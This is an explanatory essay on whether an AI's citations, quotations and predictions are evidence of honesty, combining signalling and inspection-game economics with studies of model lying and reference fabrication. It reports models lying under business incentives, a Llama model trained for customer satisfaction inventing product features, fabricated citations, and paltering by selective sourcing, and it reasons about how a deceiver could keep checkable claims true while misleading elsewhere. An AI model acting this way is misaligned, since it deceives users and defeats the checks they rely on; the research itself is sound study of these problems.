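# Checkable claims, citations and predictions as evidence that an AI system is honest

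## Honesty, accuracy and the idea of a signal

AI assistants often include things in their answers that a reader can check, such as links to sources, quotations, dated forecasts and code that anyone can run. A claim is checkable if the reader has some way of finding out that it is false when it is false. Readers naturally trust an assistant more for making such claims, though that extra trust may not be justified.

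A person with high blood pressure might ask an AI assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The assistant replies that an occasional dose is usually fine but that regular use can strain the kidneys, and it links to a drug regulator's page, a review article and a clinical trial. The person has not opened any of the links and may never do so. What should they infer about the assistant from the presence of the links? Whether the assistant was trying to tell the truth is a separate question from whether its answer is right, and it matters most for the parts of the answer that nobody will check.

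### Being honest and being right

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of lying in language models, separates honesty from accuracy using three quantities: what the system states (S), what it believes (B) and what is true (T). Accuracy compares B with T, while honesty compares S with B. A lie is a statement that differs from B, made so that the receiver will accept it as true. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The test puts the model under pressure, for example by asking it to write a flattering press statement, then elicits its belief with neutral questions about the same fact and checks whether the statement contradicts that belief.

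Across 27 models, the latest from early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Those models are old now and the figures may not hold for current ones, but they show that a system that knows more is not necessarily more honest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives several human cases in which honesty and accuracy differ. George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes it but is wrong, so he has made an error, not told a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by sending them to a cemetery to look for his comrade, and the comrade happens to be there. On the usual definition the prisoner lied, although his statement was true. In a third case, John asks Mary whether she has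 seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true but misleading, because she went on a date with Valentino last night.

Mary's answer is a palter, a true statement meant to mislead. If honesty requires both saying what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs, she does not meet the second requirement. The MASK test would not detect this because it counts only explicit falsehoods. An assistant could also palter by linking to three sound studies and leaving out a fourth that found the opposite.

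Indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", differs from lying. In a passage quoted in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025), he describes a statement that rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this indifference in *Machine Bullshit*. They estimate the probability p that a model internally gives to a statement, record whether the model asserts the statement (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0), and compute the correlation r between p and y over many statements. A value of r near +1 means sincerity, and one near −1 means systematic lying. A value near 0 means that what the model asserts has little to do with what it believes. Their index is 1 − |r|, so sincere models and systematic liars both score low.

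Liang and colleagues also ran a simulated shop in which a small Llama model advised customers, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying them. When the model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. They conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the facts, and had not become much more confused about them. They estimate the model's beliefs only roughly, from the probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer, but the change in behaviour is large.

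Suppose the reader of the ibuprofen answer opens the third link and finds a real trial that never measured kidney function. The assistant may have mixed up two trials and "believed" the citation was good. Perhaps its internal state registered that the trial was irrelevant, and it cited the trial anyway because a third source would make the answer more persuasive. Or perhaps training had rewarded answers with three links, and nothing in the system tracked whether the third one was relevant. The text is identical in each case. The correlation that Liang and colleagues use can't distinguish these cases either, because a single statement doesn't have a correlation.

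Researchers can distinguish lies from mistakes better than a reader can, because they can question the same model again under different conditions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of this kind. An AI agent handles customer-service cases, such as a request for a refund that the company would rather not pay. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the same model neutrally what the customer is owed. They score it for deception only if it answers correctly, so ignorance is not a good explanation for a later false denial. The model then gets a business incentive to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 told no lies in this setting, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in slightly more than half of the cases.

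*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no way to tell what a model believes. Because of this difficulty, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) mostly sets belief aside. It defines an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. It also proposes holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

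That seems sensible for a regulator, who can collect statements and grade them. But for the reader of the ibuprofen answer, two good links are evidence about only two claims. They are evidence about the rest of the answer only if the assistant treats claims that nobody will check in the same way. It is therefore hard to do without the idea of honesty, even though honesty is difficult to measure.

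### Senders, receivers and signals

Economists model this problem with a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver who must decide how to act on what the sender communicates. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes two extremes. In cheap talk, the sender can lie without penalty and the receiver cannot verify the message. In verifiable disclosure, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom modelled in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie.

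An answer with links falls between the extremes. An assistant can put a false sentence next to a genuine link, but a reader might open the link and notice the error. Kartik's own model covers this middle ground by giving the sender a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. One of his examples is a taxpayer who faces a random audit. Senders in the model nearly always exaggerate, but they exaggerate less as the penalty rises and come close to telling the truth when it is very high.

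A message can also be informative because of who is willing to send it. Spence (1973) worked this out for education in *Job Market Signaling*. In his model, workers have productivity 1 or 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs low-productivity workers y and high-productivity workers y/2, and makes neither group more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. Low-productivity workers forgo the schooling if 1 > 2 − y\*, and high-productivity workers get it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so the groups behave differently when y\* is between 1 and 2. At y\* = 1.5, for instance, schooling would leave a low-productivity worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and a high-productivity worker with 1.25 instead of 1. Education is then a *separating signal*, because the employer can infer workers' productivity from it. If y\* is 0.5,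 both groups get the schooling and the employer learns nothing from it, which is called *pooling*. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less productive workers more; if it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice. For honesty, the types are honest and dishonest senders, and the question is whether dishonest senders stand to lose more by exposing their claims to refutation.

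Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender who can say anything without penalty can still convey some information if the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough. In the standard example, the sender sees a number ω, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to pick an action equal to ω, and the sender wants the action to be slightly higher, at ω + b. The sender cannot credibly report ω exactly, because a sender who expected to be believed would exaggerate. The sender can credibly reveal which of several intervals contains ω, where each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.01, there can be at most seven intervals. With b = 0.12, there can be at most two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and once b reaches 0.25 the sender conveys nothing. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory,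 points out that such messages also convey nothing in the simple case where the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. This applies to "You can trust me", since honest and dishonest senders both want the receiver to believe it.

Language models do not play this game as the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the sender's role and told them the payoffs. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias, b. On a scale from 0, where the messages carry no information, to 1, where they carry all of it, the models averaged about 0.82 at b = 0.12, against 0.18 for the best equilibrium. Nearly every report was false by a fixed amount, but any receiver who knows b can subtract it. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt gave the number of intervals,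 the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. They could play strategically but mostly didn't, so the calculating sender of economic theory is better treated as a case to guard against than as a description of these systems.

### What a receiver can check

Checkable claims differ in what would refute them, and even more in who could do it and when.

| Kind of claim | What would refute it | Who could refute it | When |
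|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The source does not exist, or does not support the sentence that cites it | For existence, anyone who can search; for support, someone who can open and understand the source | At once |
| Quotation | The words are not in the source, or their context reverses the meaning | Anyone with the full text | At once |
| Prediction | The event turns out otherwise | Anyone who kept the prediction and can observe the outcome | After the predicted date |
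| Proof or computation | A step that does not follow, a counterexample, or a rerun with another result | Someone with the training, or a checking program | At once in principle |
| Report of the system's own actions | Records that show a different action, or none | Whoever holds the logs or can inspect the affected system | As long as the records last |

A citation contains two claims, that the source exists and that it supports the statement. The first is easy to check, but the reader of a medical answer most needs to know whether the second is true. No one, including the sender, can check a prediction on the day it is made. If the prediction is a probability, a single outcome will rarely show whether it was a good one.

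A proof can in principle be checked as soon as it is published, but errors in it can go uncorrected for decades. Crawford and Sobel published theirs in a leading journal in 1982, with every step open to inspection. In 2021, Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* gave a counterexample to some of its statements and a corrected version. The theorem itself still holds. Nobody need suspect Crawford and Sobel of dishonesty, so the case shows that a false statement found by a check can be an honest mistake.

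The gap between what a system knows and what a user can check is widest when the system reports its own actions. In the customer-service test above, the researchers judged the outcome by the state of the simulated company's system, so an agent that announces a refund without issuing one gets no credit for the announcement. A real customer usually can't see the company's system and finds out when the money fails to arrive.

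### Credit for taking a risk

*Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957) is a well-known earlier source in the philosophy of science for the idea that a claim deserves credit for being open to refutation. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars whose light passes near the sun would appear slightly shifted away from it. Astronomers tested this in 1919 by comparing photographs of the stars taken during an eclipse with photographs taken at night. If the shift had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted. Popper argues that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory. He contrasts this with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who could fit any case into his theory of inferiority feelings, and with soothsayers, who predict so vaguely that they can hardly be wrong.

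AI systems also use the soothsayer's method of making claims too vague to refute. Liang and colleagues list weasel words as a form of bullshit, and their example is a sales line saying that studies suggest a product "may" help in "some" cases, which no study could refute. If the ibuprofen answer said only that some experts advise caution, it would be just as hard to refute, so it would deserve little credit for turning out right.

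Popper, though, was trying to tell science from pseudo-science, not to judge whether speakers were sincere, and he says that even the truth of a theory was a separate problem. The eclipse would have tested relativity just as severely if Einstein had privately thought it was nonsense. Unlike a theory, a speaker can choose which claims to expose to testing and may have a fair idea of who will check them. A risky claim that survives a check deserves some credit, but whether the speaker does too depends on what a dishonest speaker would have done in the same position. To know whether an AI system's checkable claims are evidence of its honesty, we therefore have to ask whether an honest system would make them and a dishonest one would not.

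## When the risk of being refuted separates honest from dishonest senders

A dishonest assistant could make its answer about ibuprofen more persuasive by adding a study that does not exist. Let V be what the sender gains if the reader believes the invention, and L what it loses if someone catches it. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that somebody both checks the false claim and recognises it as false. The sender gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average the invention is worth

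(1 − p)V − pL.

Leaving the study out is worth 0 on this scale. Deceit therefore fails to pay when pL is greater than (1 − p)V. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(V + L) > V, and so

p > V/(V + L).

Suppose a sender gains V = 1 if its deceit goes undetected and loses L = 2 if it is detected. It then expects to gain from deceit only if it puts the probability of detection, p, below one third. If p is one half, it expects to lose 0.5 per attempt on average, and if p is one fifth, it expects to gain 0.4. If L = 0, the sender expects to gain from deceit unless detection is certain, in which case it breaks even. If p is 1%, L must be more than 99 times V to deter deceit.

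The detection probability p can be much lower than the share of claims that readers check, because a reader may open a source and not notice that it fails to support the text. If readers open every link but recognise only 30% of the bad ones, p is 30%, and a dishonest sender with V = 1 and L = 2 still gains slightly on average.

The sender's payoff from honesty may also not be zero. If a plain "I don't know" is worth W to the sender, the threshold falls to (V − W)/(V + L). With W = 0.4 and the other numbers as before, detection one time in five is enough. Rewarding admissions of ignorance can therefore reduce the amount of checking needed.

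Citing separates honest from dishonest senders only if honest senders still find it worthwhile, and they make mistakes too. Suppose a share e of an honest sender's citations are bad, and the receiver, who cannot tell a mistake from a lie, punishes both alike. An honest sender's citation then has probability ep of being refuted, and citing is worthwhile as long as ep(V + L) < V. With e = 5%, V = 1 and L = 2, this holds for any p. With L = 99, it holds only while p is below 20%. A penalty that large deters invention even if readers catch barely more than 1% of bad citations, but it would also stop honest senders from citing if detection became common.

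When the risk of being refuted separates honest from dishonest senders, it does so because honest senders have fewer false claims to expose. Spence similarly assumes that schooling is less of a burden for more productive workers. A deceiver avoids the extra risk if it keeps its checkable claims true and misleads in other ways.

### What a model stands to lose

Economists usually think of L as a fine, a lost customer or a damaged reputation. A language model pays no fines, and what replaces them is not obvious. Any figure for L for a language model is a guess, but we can identify possible sources of the loss.

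During training, a grader that spots an invented source can give the answer a low score, and training then makes similar answers less likely, whether or not the model foresees the penalty or minds it. Suppose an answer with an invented source scores 1 when the grader misses the invention and −2 when the grader spots it, while an answer without the source scores 0. Training will then tend to favour invention if the grader spots fewer than a third of the cases. The grader's detection rate is the one that matters here, because a reader who finds an invented study after release affects the model only if the complaint reaches the developer and the developer trains on it.

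A developer may also replace a model that keeps inventing sources. The prospect of replacement deters the model only if the model takes it into account when writing an answer. Otherwise the developer bears the loss, which affects later models only through how the developer responds.

Readers can also stop using an assistant, which costs the company that sells it. Suppose each future exchange is worth v to the company, discounted by a factor δ below 1 for each step into the future. Losing all of those exchanges then costs L = vδ/(1 − δ). If a lie would bring in V = 1 and each exchange is worth 0.1, then with δ = 0.95, L is 1.9 and the threshold for p is 34%. With δ = 0.99, L is 9.9 and the threshold is 9%. So a company that expects to keep its customers for years needs less checking to keep it honest.

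That calculation assumes that customers carry out their threat to leave. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated dealings in which the sender is the receiver's only expert. The natural rule is for the receiver to ignore the sender forever after detecting a lie. But at that point both would do better to start again than to stop communicating, and a sender who foresees this has less to fear from being caught. The paper proves that arrangements which survive such renegotiation always leave the receiver some distance short of the best outcome. A reader who can choose among several comparable assistants can probably threaten to leave more credibly than one who depends on a single specialist tool.

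The number of fabrications also matters, because a reader who finds one invented source may throw out the whole answer. The relevant probability is therefore the chance of catching at least one. If each invention has an independent 1% chance of detection, an answer with ten of them has a 9.6% chance of being caught, and an answer with fifty has a 39% chance. With V = 1 and L = 2 for the answer as a whole, the sender would gain on average from ten inventions but lose from fifty. A single false sentence in an otherwise sound answer carries the least risk for the sender, even if that sentence is about kidney damage and could harm the patient.

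### What a passed check is worth

Because honest senders err, one bad citation does not prove dishonesty, just as one good citation does not prove honesty. How far either result should move a reader depends on how much more often it occurs with one type of sender than with the other:

odds of honesty after the check = odds before × P(result if honest) / P(result if dishonest).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses this form of Bayes' rule to define good and bad news in economic models. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, because such a signal changes nobody's beliefs. Links that nobody has opened are neutral if honest and dishonest assistants add them equally often.

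Opening a model's citations to check them can help a reader tell whether it is honest. If an honest model's citations hold up 95% of the time and a careless fabricator's hold up 30% of the time, each passed check multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Two passed checks multiply the odds by about ten, and ten multiply them by about 101,000. After ten passed checks, a reader who began by thinking the fabricator a thousand times more likely would be about 99% sure that the model is honest.

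The honest model fails a check with probability 0.05 and the dishonest model with probability 0.70, so a failed check divides the odds of honesty by 14. Even so, nine passes and one failure together multiply those odds by about 2,300. The honest model has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten checks, so a reader who rejects any assistant after its first bad citation will reject many honest ones.

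Multiplying the ratios assumes that the checks are independent. If all ten citations came from the same search and would all have passed or failed together, ten passes count as one, and the combined ratio is only 3.2. The large combined ratio also assumes a careless fabricator. If a deceiver's checkable citations are as good as the honest model's, each pass has a ratio of 1, so even ten passes don't help distinguish the two.

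### When silence is suspicious

An assistant that cites nothing cannot fail a citation check. A reader should hold the lack of citations against it only if it could easily have shown some evidence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a seller of apples to show why buyers should be suspicious of missing or vague claims. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and the buyer can count them after the sale. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or print something vague such as "at least three", but may not print anything false. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said so. Similarly, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven. Since the buyer assumes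 the lowest number the label allows, the seller does best to print the exact number.

Economists call this *unravelling*. Sellers with the fullest boxes want to stand out, so they label their boxes. Buyers then expect unlabelled boxes to hold less, which gives sellers of the next-fullest boxes a reason to label theirs, and so on down to the empty ones. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot alter it. A buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything.

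Grossman's sellers have a reason not to lie because they back their claims with warranties. A diamond seller can promise in writing to take the stone back if an independent party finds that it weighs less than stated, and buyers treat a claim without such a warranty as if the seller had said nothing. The claim must also be precise enough to check. Grossman's example of a claim too vague to check is a doctor's statement, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A link in an assistant's answer is precise enough, but it usually comes without a warranty, so the argument applies only if something else penalizes false claims.

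An assistant with a search tool can easily show evidence, so if it makes a surprising medical claim without a source, a reader has some reason to wonder why. But the suspicion can be misplaced, and in several well-studied cases unravelling stops before senders disclose everything.

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, gave the best-known reason in 1985: the receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence to show. In the apple example, suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that a quarter of sellers cannot know or prove how many are in theirs. Buyers can no longer treat a missing label as proof of an empty box, since some honest sellers have nothing to print. In equilibrium, buyers value an unlabelled box at 33 apples. Informed sellers with more than 33 print the number, and those with fewer leave the box unlabelled so that buyers can't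 tell them from uninformed sellers. Half of all boxes go unlabelled, and a seller with 5 apples gets the price of 33. If only 1% of sellers were uninformed, the cut-off would fall to about 9 apples, so wider access to evidence makes hiding harder but does not end it.

A reader of an AI answer is often in the position of Dye's receiver. When the assistant gives no source, it may have found an unfavourable one, or nobody may have studied the question. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a related problem, in which the sender runs experiments in private and the receiver does not know how many. The disclosed results are genuine, but the receiver cannot tell whether any were withheld. Under general conditions, this sender does as well as one who could commit in advance to the most persuasive disclosure policy. An assistant that links to three sound studies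 and leaves out a fourth has a similar advantage if the reader cannot see its search history.

Unravelling can also stall when the receiver has only a yes-or-no decision to make. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that the classic argument relies on a buyer who buys a little more whenever quality looks a little better. If the price is fixed and the buyer will take the box as long as they expect it to hold at least 40 apples, the argument fails. Without labels, they expect 50, so they buy. A seller with 90 apples then gains nothing by saying so, and a seller with 5 also makes a sale. Someone deciding whether to take an ibuprofen tablet is closer to this buyer than to Grossman's. If a confident answer without sources is enough to persuade them, even an assistant with excellent evidence has little to gain by showing it.

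In other cases the sender has the same reason to keep quiet whatever the evidence shows. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, describe a centrist incumbent who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the country better. The voter gets 1 from electing the better challenger, 0 from electing the worse one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. The incumbent would lose if the voter learned which challenger is better, but a voter who learns nothing keeps the incumbent. There is an equilibrium in which the voter takes silence as a sign that one particular challenger is better, and so the truth comes out. Gieczewski and Titova argue that this reading of silence is implausible, because the incumbent would want to stay silent whichever challenger is better. Missing evidence counts against a sender only if a sender with good news would have wanted to share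 it.

### Why perfect separation does not last

If checks worked so well that every sender told the truth, checking would never find a lie, and readers who spend time or money on it would stop. Then p would fall to zero, and senders would again gain from lying.

Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it for police and criminals, but it fits readers and senders equally well. Checking a claim lowers a reader's payoff by k, and catching a false one raises it by r, where r is greater than k. An undetected lie raises the sender's payoff by V, and a detected one lowers it by L. If senders always lie, readers should check, but if readers always check, senders should tell the truth. If senders always tell the truth, readers should stop checking, and then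 senders should lie. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Readers check at the rate V/(V + L), which is the deterrence threshold again, and senders lie at the rate k/r.

For example, if a check takes two minutes and catching a false claim saves the reader forty, senders lie 5% of the time, because at that rate a check saves, on average, the two minutes it takes. With V = 1 and L = 2, readers check a third of the claims.

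If the penalty rises from 2 to 9, readers need to check only 10% of claims, so they check less, but senders still lie 5% of the time. Making checks quicker or more rewarding does reduce lying in this equilibrium. If a check took thirty seconds instead of two minutes, senders would lie only 1.25% of the time.

Ishikawa and Fontanari call the failure of penalties to reduce offending the central paradox of the game, and ask whether it holds when people copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, the rates of lying and checking circle around the equilibrium without settling. Checking declines when the rate of lying falls below k/r, and lying spreads again once the rate of checking falls below V/(V + L). In smaller populations, chance eventually pushes the system to an extreme, and the size of the penalty matters. High penalties tend to eliminate offending, as do penalties barely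 larger than the gain. Offenders are most likely to take over at penalties in between.

When inspectors are very scarce in their model, the outcome depends on how common offending is at the start. If it starts below k/r, the inspectors soon learn that checking isn't worthwhile, all of them stop, and everyone ends up offending. If it starts above k/r, the inspectors all learn to check and offending dies out. A system with few checkers may therefore be most at risk when it looks most honest. This result assumes that people only copy one another, so checking cannot return once the last checker has given up. Real readers can start checking again after a scandal, so the cycles are a better guide than the collapse.

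The inspection game treats all senders as opportunists. Adding senders who never lie can make lying safer for the rest. If k/r is still 5% and 97% of senders never lie, then at most 3% of claims are false, leaving honest mistakes aside, even when the other senders lie every time. Because 3% is below 5%, checking a random claim isn't worthwhile. Readers can reasonably trust claims without checking them, so the dishonest senders can lie without risk.

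Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, models a single relationship of this sort over time. In each period, the sender chooses whether to deceive, and the receiver chooses whether to trust or to pay for a check that always reveals the truth. The sender might be a type that never deceives, and the receiver might be a type that always checks. Each gradually learns about the other. In the basic version, a detected lie ends the relationship.

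Let λ be the receiver's belief that the sender is the honest type, and σ the probability that the other type deceives in a given period. After a check that finds the truth, Lukyanov updates the belief to

λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − σ)).

If λ starts at 0.5 and σ is 0.4, one such check raises λ to 0.63. Three raise it to 0.82 if σ stays the same. If the receiver trusts the sender without checking, λ does not change, so a long period without complaints is not evidence of honesty if nobody was checking.

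In equilibrium, the receiver checks only while the sender's reputation, λ, is low enough, so checks taper off as that reputation grows. The strategic sender deceives only when it thinks the receiver is unlikely enough to be the type that always checks. The receiver checks over a wider range of beliefs when the sender is more tempted to deceive, and over a narrower range when checking takes more effort. If both sides care more about the future, less checking is enough to keep the sender honest. Detected lies cluster after bursts of checking, so a sudden run of scandals may reflect more checking rather than more lying.

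Lukyanov also shows that threatening a fixed period of probation, during which the receiver checks everything, can support the same behaviour as threatening to end the relationship permanently. For a reader who has only one good assistant available, checking everything for a month is an easier threat to carry out than never using it again.

Checking less as a sender's reputation improves is sensible for a receiver who decides on each check separately, but it leaves most of a well-regarded sender's later claims unexamined. The receiver can avoid this by committing in advance to random spot checks and continuing them even when they no longer seem worth the effort.

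### What cheaper checks change

The inspection game suggests that cheaper checks should mean fewer lies. But a sender who cannot lie can still respond to cheaper checks by changing how much it discloses. *Bayesian Persuasion and Costly State Verification* (Pramanik, Roy and Venkatesh, 2026) describes the trade-off for a sender facing a decision-maker who can pay to learn the truth. Disclosing more makes a check less likely but reduces what the sender can gain by persuasion.

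In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) modelled a sender addressing a large audience whose members differ in how easily they can check its claims. They concluded that the sender always makes its public message less informative when fact-checking becomes easier. The current version, *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (October 2026), concludes instead that easier checking can make the sender disclose either more or less.

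In the new model, the sender wants receivers to accept something, such as a product, and pays for any public information it provides. If all receivers need the same degree of confidence before they accept, the effect of easier checking depends on how expensive that information is. When it is cheap, the sender responds by giving receivers better information, so that fewer of them discover that a recommended product is bad. When it is expensive, the sender may provide less information and let receivers find the good products for themselves. The effect is more complicated if receivers differ in how much confidence they need.

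In one case in the paper, receivers check more often and still end up worse informed and worse off. The following numbers satisfy the conditions for that case. A product is good 20% of the time, and receivers accept it only if they think it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The sender publishes an analysis that reveals 60% of products to be bad and leaves the other 40% equally likely to be good or bad. Receivers' checking costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.83, on a scale where a wrong decision costs 1. For the uncertain products, 60% of receivers find a check worthwhile. Overall, receivers check 24% of the time and decide wrongly 8% of the time.

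If the highest checking cost falls to 0.5, the sender stops publishing the analysis. At even odds every receiver would check and reject all the remaining bad products, so the analysis would no longer bring in enough acceptances to cover its cost. Without it, receivers reject any product they don't check. They check 40% of the time and miss the good products the rest of the time, so their rate of wrong decisions rises to 12%. They spend less on checking, but the savings don't make up for the extra mistakes, and both they and the sender end up worse off.

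This is possible in one particular model, but nobody has shown that AI systems behave this way. The model's senders can withhold information but cannot misstate it, and they know how hard it is for their audience to check. A developer that found sourced answers expensive to produce might face a similar choice. Anyone trying to make AI answers easier to check could usefully measure how much the answers disclose as well as how often people check them.

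Lukyanov and Safaryan also consider receivers who share what they find. Each has less reason to check, because someone else may do it. If two receivers would each check 70% of the time on their own, automatically sharing results lowers each one's rate of checking to 41%, and the chance that a given receiver learns the truth falls from 70% to 65%. They are still better off on average, because they do less checking. If they would each check only 30% of the time on their own, sharing lowers that rate to 23% but raises the chance of learning the truth from 30% to 41%. Sharing therefore helps most to spread the truth when few people would check on their own.

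## What an AI citation lets a reader check, and how often it fails

The value of a passed check depends on which faults it could have detected. The easiest way to check a citation is to click on it, but clicking can reveal only some of the possible faults.

### Six questions about one sentence

Suppose the assistant tells the person with high blood pressure that taking ibuprofen every day alongside lisinopril reduced kidney function in 12% of patients, and links to a clinical trial. A full check of that sentence would ask:

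1. Does the source exist?
2. Can the reader open it?
3. Does it contain the statement?
4. Does it support the claim as worded?
5. Did the assistant choose it fairly from the available evidence?
6. Did the assistant rely on it, or attach it to an answer it would have given anyway?

Clicking a citation's link shows whether it opens, but not always whether the source exists. The page may have been taken down, or the link may open the wrong document. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The identifier belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine, although the figure was roughly right and the model had named the right trial in its text.

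A working link may still lead to a paywall. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to expert questions. Depending on the model, websites refused automated access to between 7% and 17% of the links, and most of these sites were academic publishers. Nearly all such pages exist, but a reader without a subscription may see only an abstract.

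The reader has to search the trial's full text to find out whether it contains the 12% figure. Even if it does, the figure might describe patients who already had kidney disease or who took a much higher dose, in which case it wouldn't support the sentence that cites the trial.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether exact quotations support the claims they accompany. They had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quotation, which a program can compare with the source. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but a language model acting as judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the others had partial support. The researchers then searched the guideline sections the model had used and found passages that raised the share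 of fully supported claims to 85.1%. So the model usually had the evidence but quoted too little of it, and a reader who saw only the quotations could not have known that.

A reader can check every study an assistant cites without learning whether they are a fair sample, because the citations don't show which studies it left out. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* compared chatbots' advice on knee injuries with two professional guidelines. Gemini cited 25 PubMed articles, and 23 of them properly supported its statements, but none of the 25 was among the studies that the guidelines used. The guidelines may have missed good studies, so this doesn't prove that Gemini chose badly.

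The source may also be poor evidence. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and found that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. A reader can open such a page and find the claim there word for word, although nobody may have checked the page's contents.

Whether the assistant relied on the source is a question about how it produced the answer. No amount of reading will settle that.

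### How systems produce citations

How a model produces citations strongly affects how likely some faults are. A model without a search tool has to generate references from what it learned in training. It predicts a plausible title, author and journal much as it predicts any other words, so the reference can look right but match no real paper.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it from memory, without web search. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title the model gave matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. These passages may have been unusually hard to source, because in 50 of them the original published reference was itself made up.

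A model citing from memory also produces references that are partly right. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was correct 97% of the time but the author list only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically real and the model had made up the rest.

One model, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 52.1% of the requests because it could not give reliable details. This lowered its fabrication rate to 10.2% of all responses, but it still fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied. Of the 26 models, 24 declined less than 3% of the time. An honest model with an unreliable memory would decline often if it could distinguish its accurate recollections from its inaccurate ones. Some models may lack that ability, so rarely declining is not enough to show that a model is dishonest.

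Many assistants now search for documents first and then use them to write their answers, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a research survey, found that 58% of methods using outside evidence work this way. Retrieval greatly reduces the number of invented papers, but the system can still find the wrong document, misread the right one, or cite a source that belongs to a nearby claim.

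Jeong's agents searched PubMed and nine other biomedical tools before answering. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to lead to a real paper. Of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% led to the wrong one according to one AI judge, and 10.6% according to another. The 0.7% figure is weak evidence that the agents rarely invented citations, because PubMed numbers its records roughly consecutively, and a garbled or made-up number will usually belong to some real article. Dead web links are better evidence of invention, since an invented web address usually leads nowhere.

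Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. A real page that the archive never saved would therefore also count as hallucinated. OpenAI's deep-research agent gave many dead links, but the archive had copies of about two thirds of the pages, which suggests that the agent found them in an outdated search index. The archive had no copy of any dead link from four other OpenAI models. Those models probably made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, although each model gave only about 18 to 35 dead links.

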